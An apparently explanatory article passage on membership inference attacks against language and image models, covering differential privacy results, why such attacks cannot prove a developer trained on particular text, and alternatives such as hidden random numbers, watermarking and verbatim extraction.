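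They also trained models on 1,000 face photographs with differential privacy, with no person appearing among both members and non-members. Without differential privacy, DIME's AUC was 0.87. With it, every attack's AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.53, whether ε was 1, 4 or 10. The formal guarantee doesn't fully explain this drop. At ε = 4 it would allow an attack to find up to 55% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and at ε = 10 it rules out almost nothing. A better attack than the five tested might still succeed at the higher values of ε.

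### Can an attack prove that a developer used someone's data?

The patient with the blog wants an answer about particular posts, perhaps one that would convince a judge. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that an ordinary attack can't provide it:

1. An attack's "yes" is convincing only if a "yes" would be unlikely had the developer not used the posts. The probability of that mistake is the false-positive rate.
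2. Measuring it would require training the model many times without the posts and attacking each version.
3. For a large commercial model, outsiders don't have the data, the training method or the money to do so.
4. Nobody can therefore say how often the attack would accuse an innocent developer.

Testing other posts that the developer can't have used may not show how often an attack would wrongly flag the patient's posts. Suppose, as an invented extreme case, that models trained without the patient's posts still give them a low loss in half of all training runs, but always give other people's posts a high loss. If the attack flags posts with a low loss, the patient would count no false alarms on the other posts, but would wrongly accuse the developer half the time.

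*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes audits that a model's owner runs before release from claims that outsiders make afterwards, which the owner may contest. Zhang and colleagues object only to using these methods for outsiders' claims, because an auditor who controls the training data can measure the false-positive rate properly.

Some researchers have tried to support outsiders' membership claims by choosing better comparison texts. An author could compare the model's loss on a published book with its loss on unpublished drafts. But once a book is published, other web pages discuss it, and a model can learn about the book from them. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. The model would have a lower loss on the Harry Potter version whether or not it was trained on the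 books. Choosing texts from just before and after the training cutoff avoids comparing a book with its drafts, but the developer may have collected that particular source a year earlier, in which case none of the tested texts would be members.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) address another doubt, that attacks on language models are too weak to be useful. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, they argue that attacks work when the attacker combines evidence from many documents. For example, if the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, an attack with an AUC of 0.55 on one paragraph reaches 0.90 when its scores are averaged over 100 independent paragraphs. But averaging also magnifies any other difference between the groups. A difference in dates that gives an AUC of 0.53 on one paragraph would give 0.77 on 100. Testing a whole blog could therefore make the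 patient's evidence much stronger, but the patient would still need to know the false-positive rate.

Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof, including one in which the data's owner adds randomness before publication. The patient could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each blog page. After the developer releases a model, the patient computes its loss on the true number and on all the alternatives, and ranks them. If the model was not trained on the number, the true one is equally likely to be at any position in the ranking, so the probability that it has one of the k lowest losses out of N possible numbers is at most k/N. A true number in the lowest 1% would therefore be evidence with a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and the test requires no retraining.

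The method is valid only if the patient adds the number before the developer collects the page and nobody else copies it into other texts. Even then, it is probably weak for a small blog. In CroissantLLM, even sequences that appeared 10 times left hardly any trace, and a developer who strips hidden text from web pages would remove the number. Watermarking spreads the random signal through the text by favouring a secretly chosen set of words. Zhang and colleagues report that a test can detect the watermark in a trained model even if only 5% of the training text carries it, but a blogger would have to let software choose some of the words.

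The remaining option is to make the model reproduce the text, as the New York Times did in its lawsuit against OpenAI. A model that never saw an article is very unlikely to continue it verbatim from a short prompt that has a huge number of plausible continuations. The false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. A long verbatim match is strong evidence that the model trained on the text, but failing to get one is only weak evidence that it didn't. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that their attack had correctly identified. They estimated that even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.
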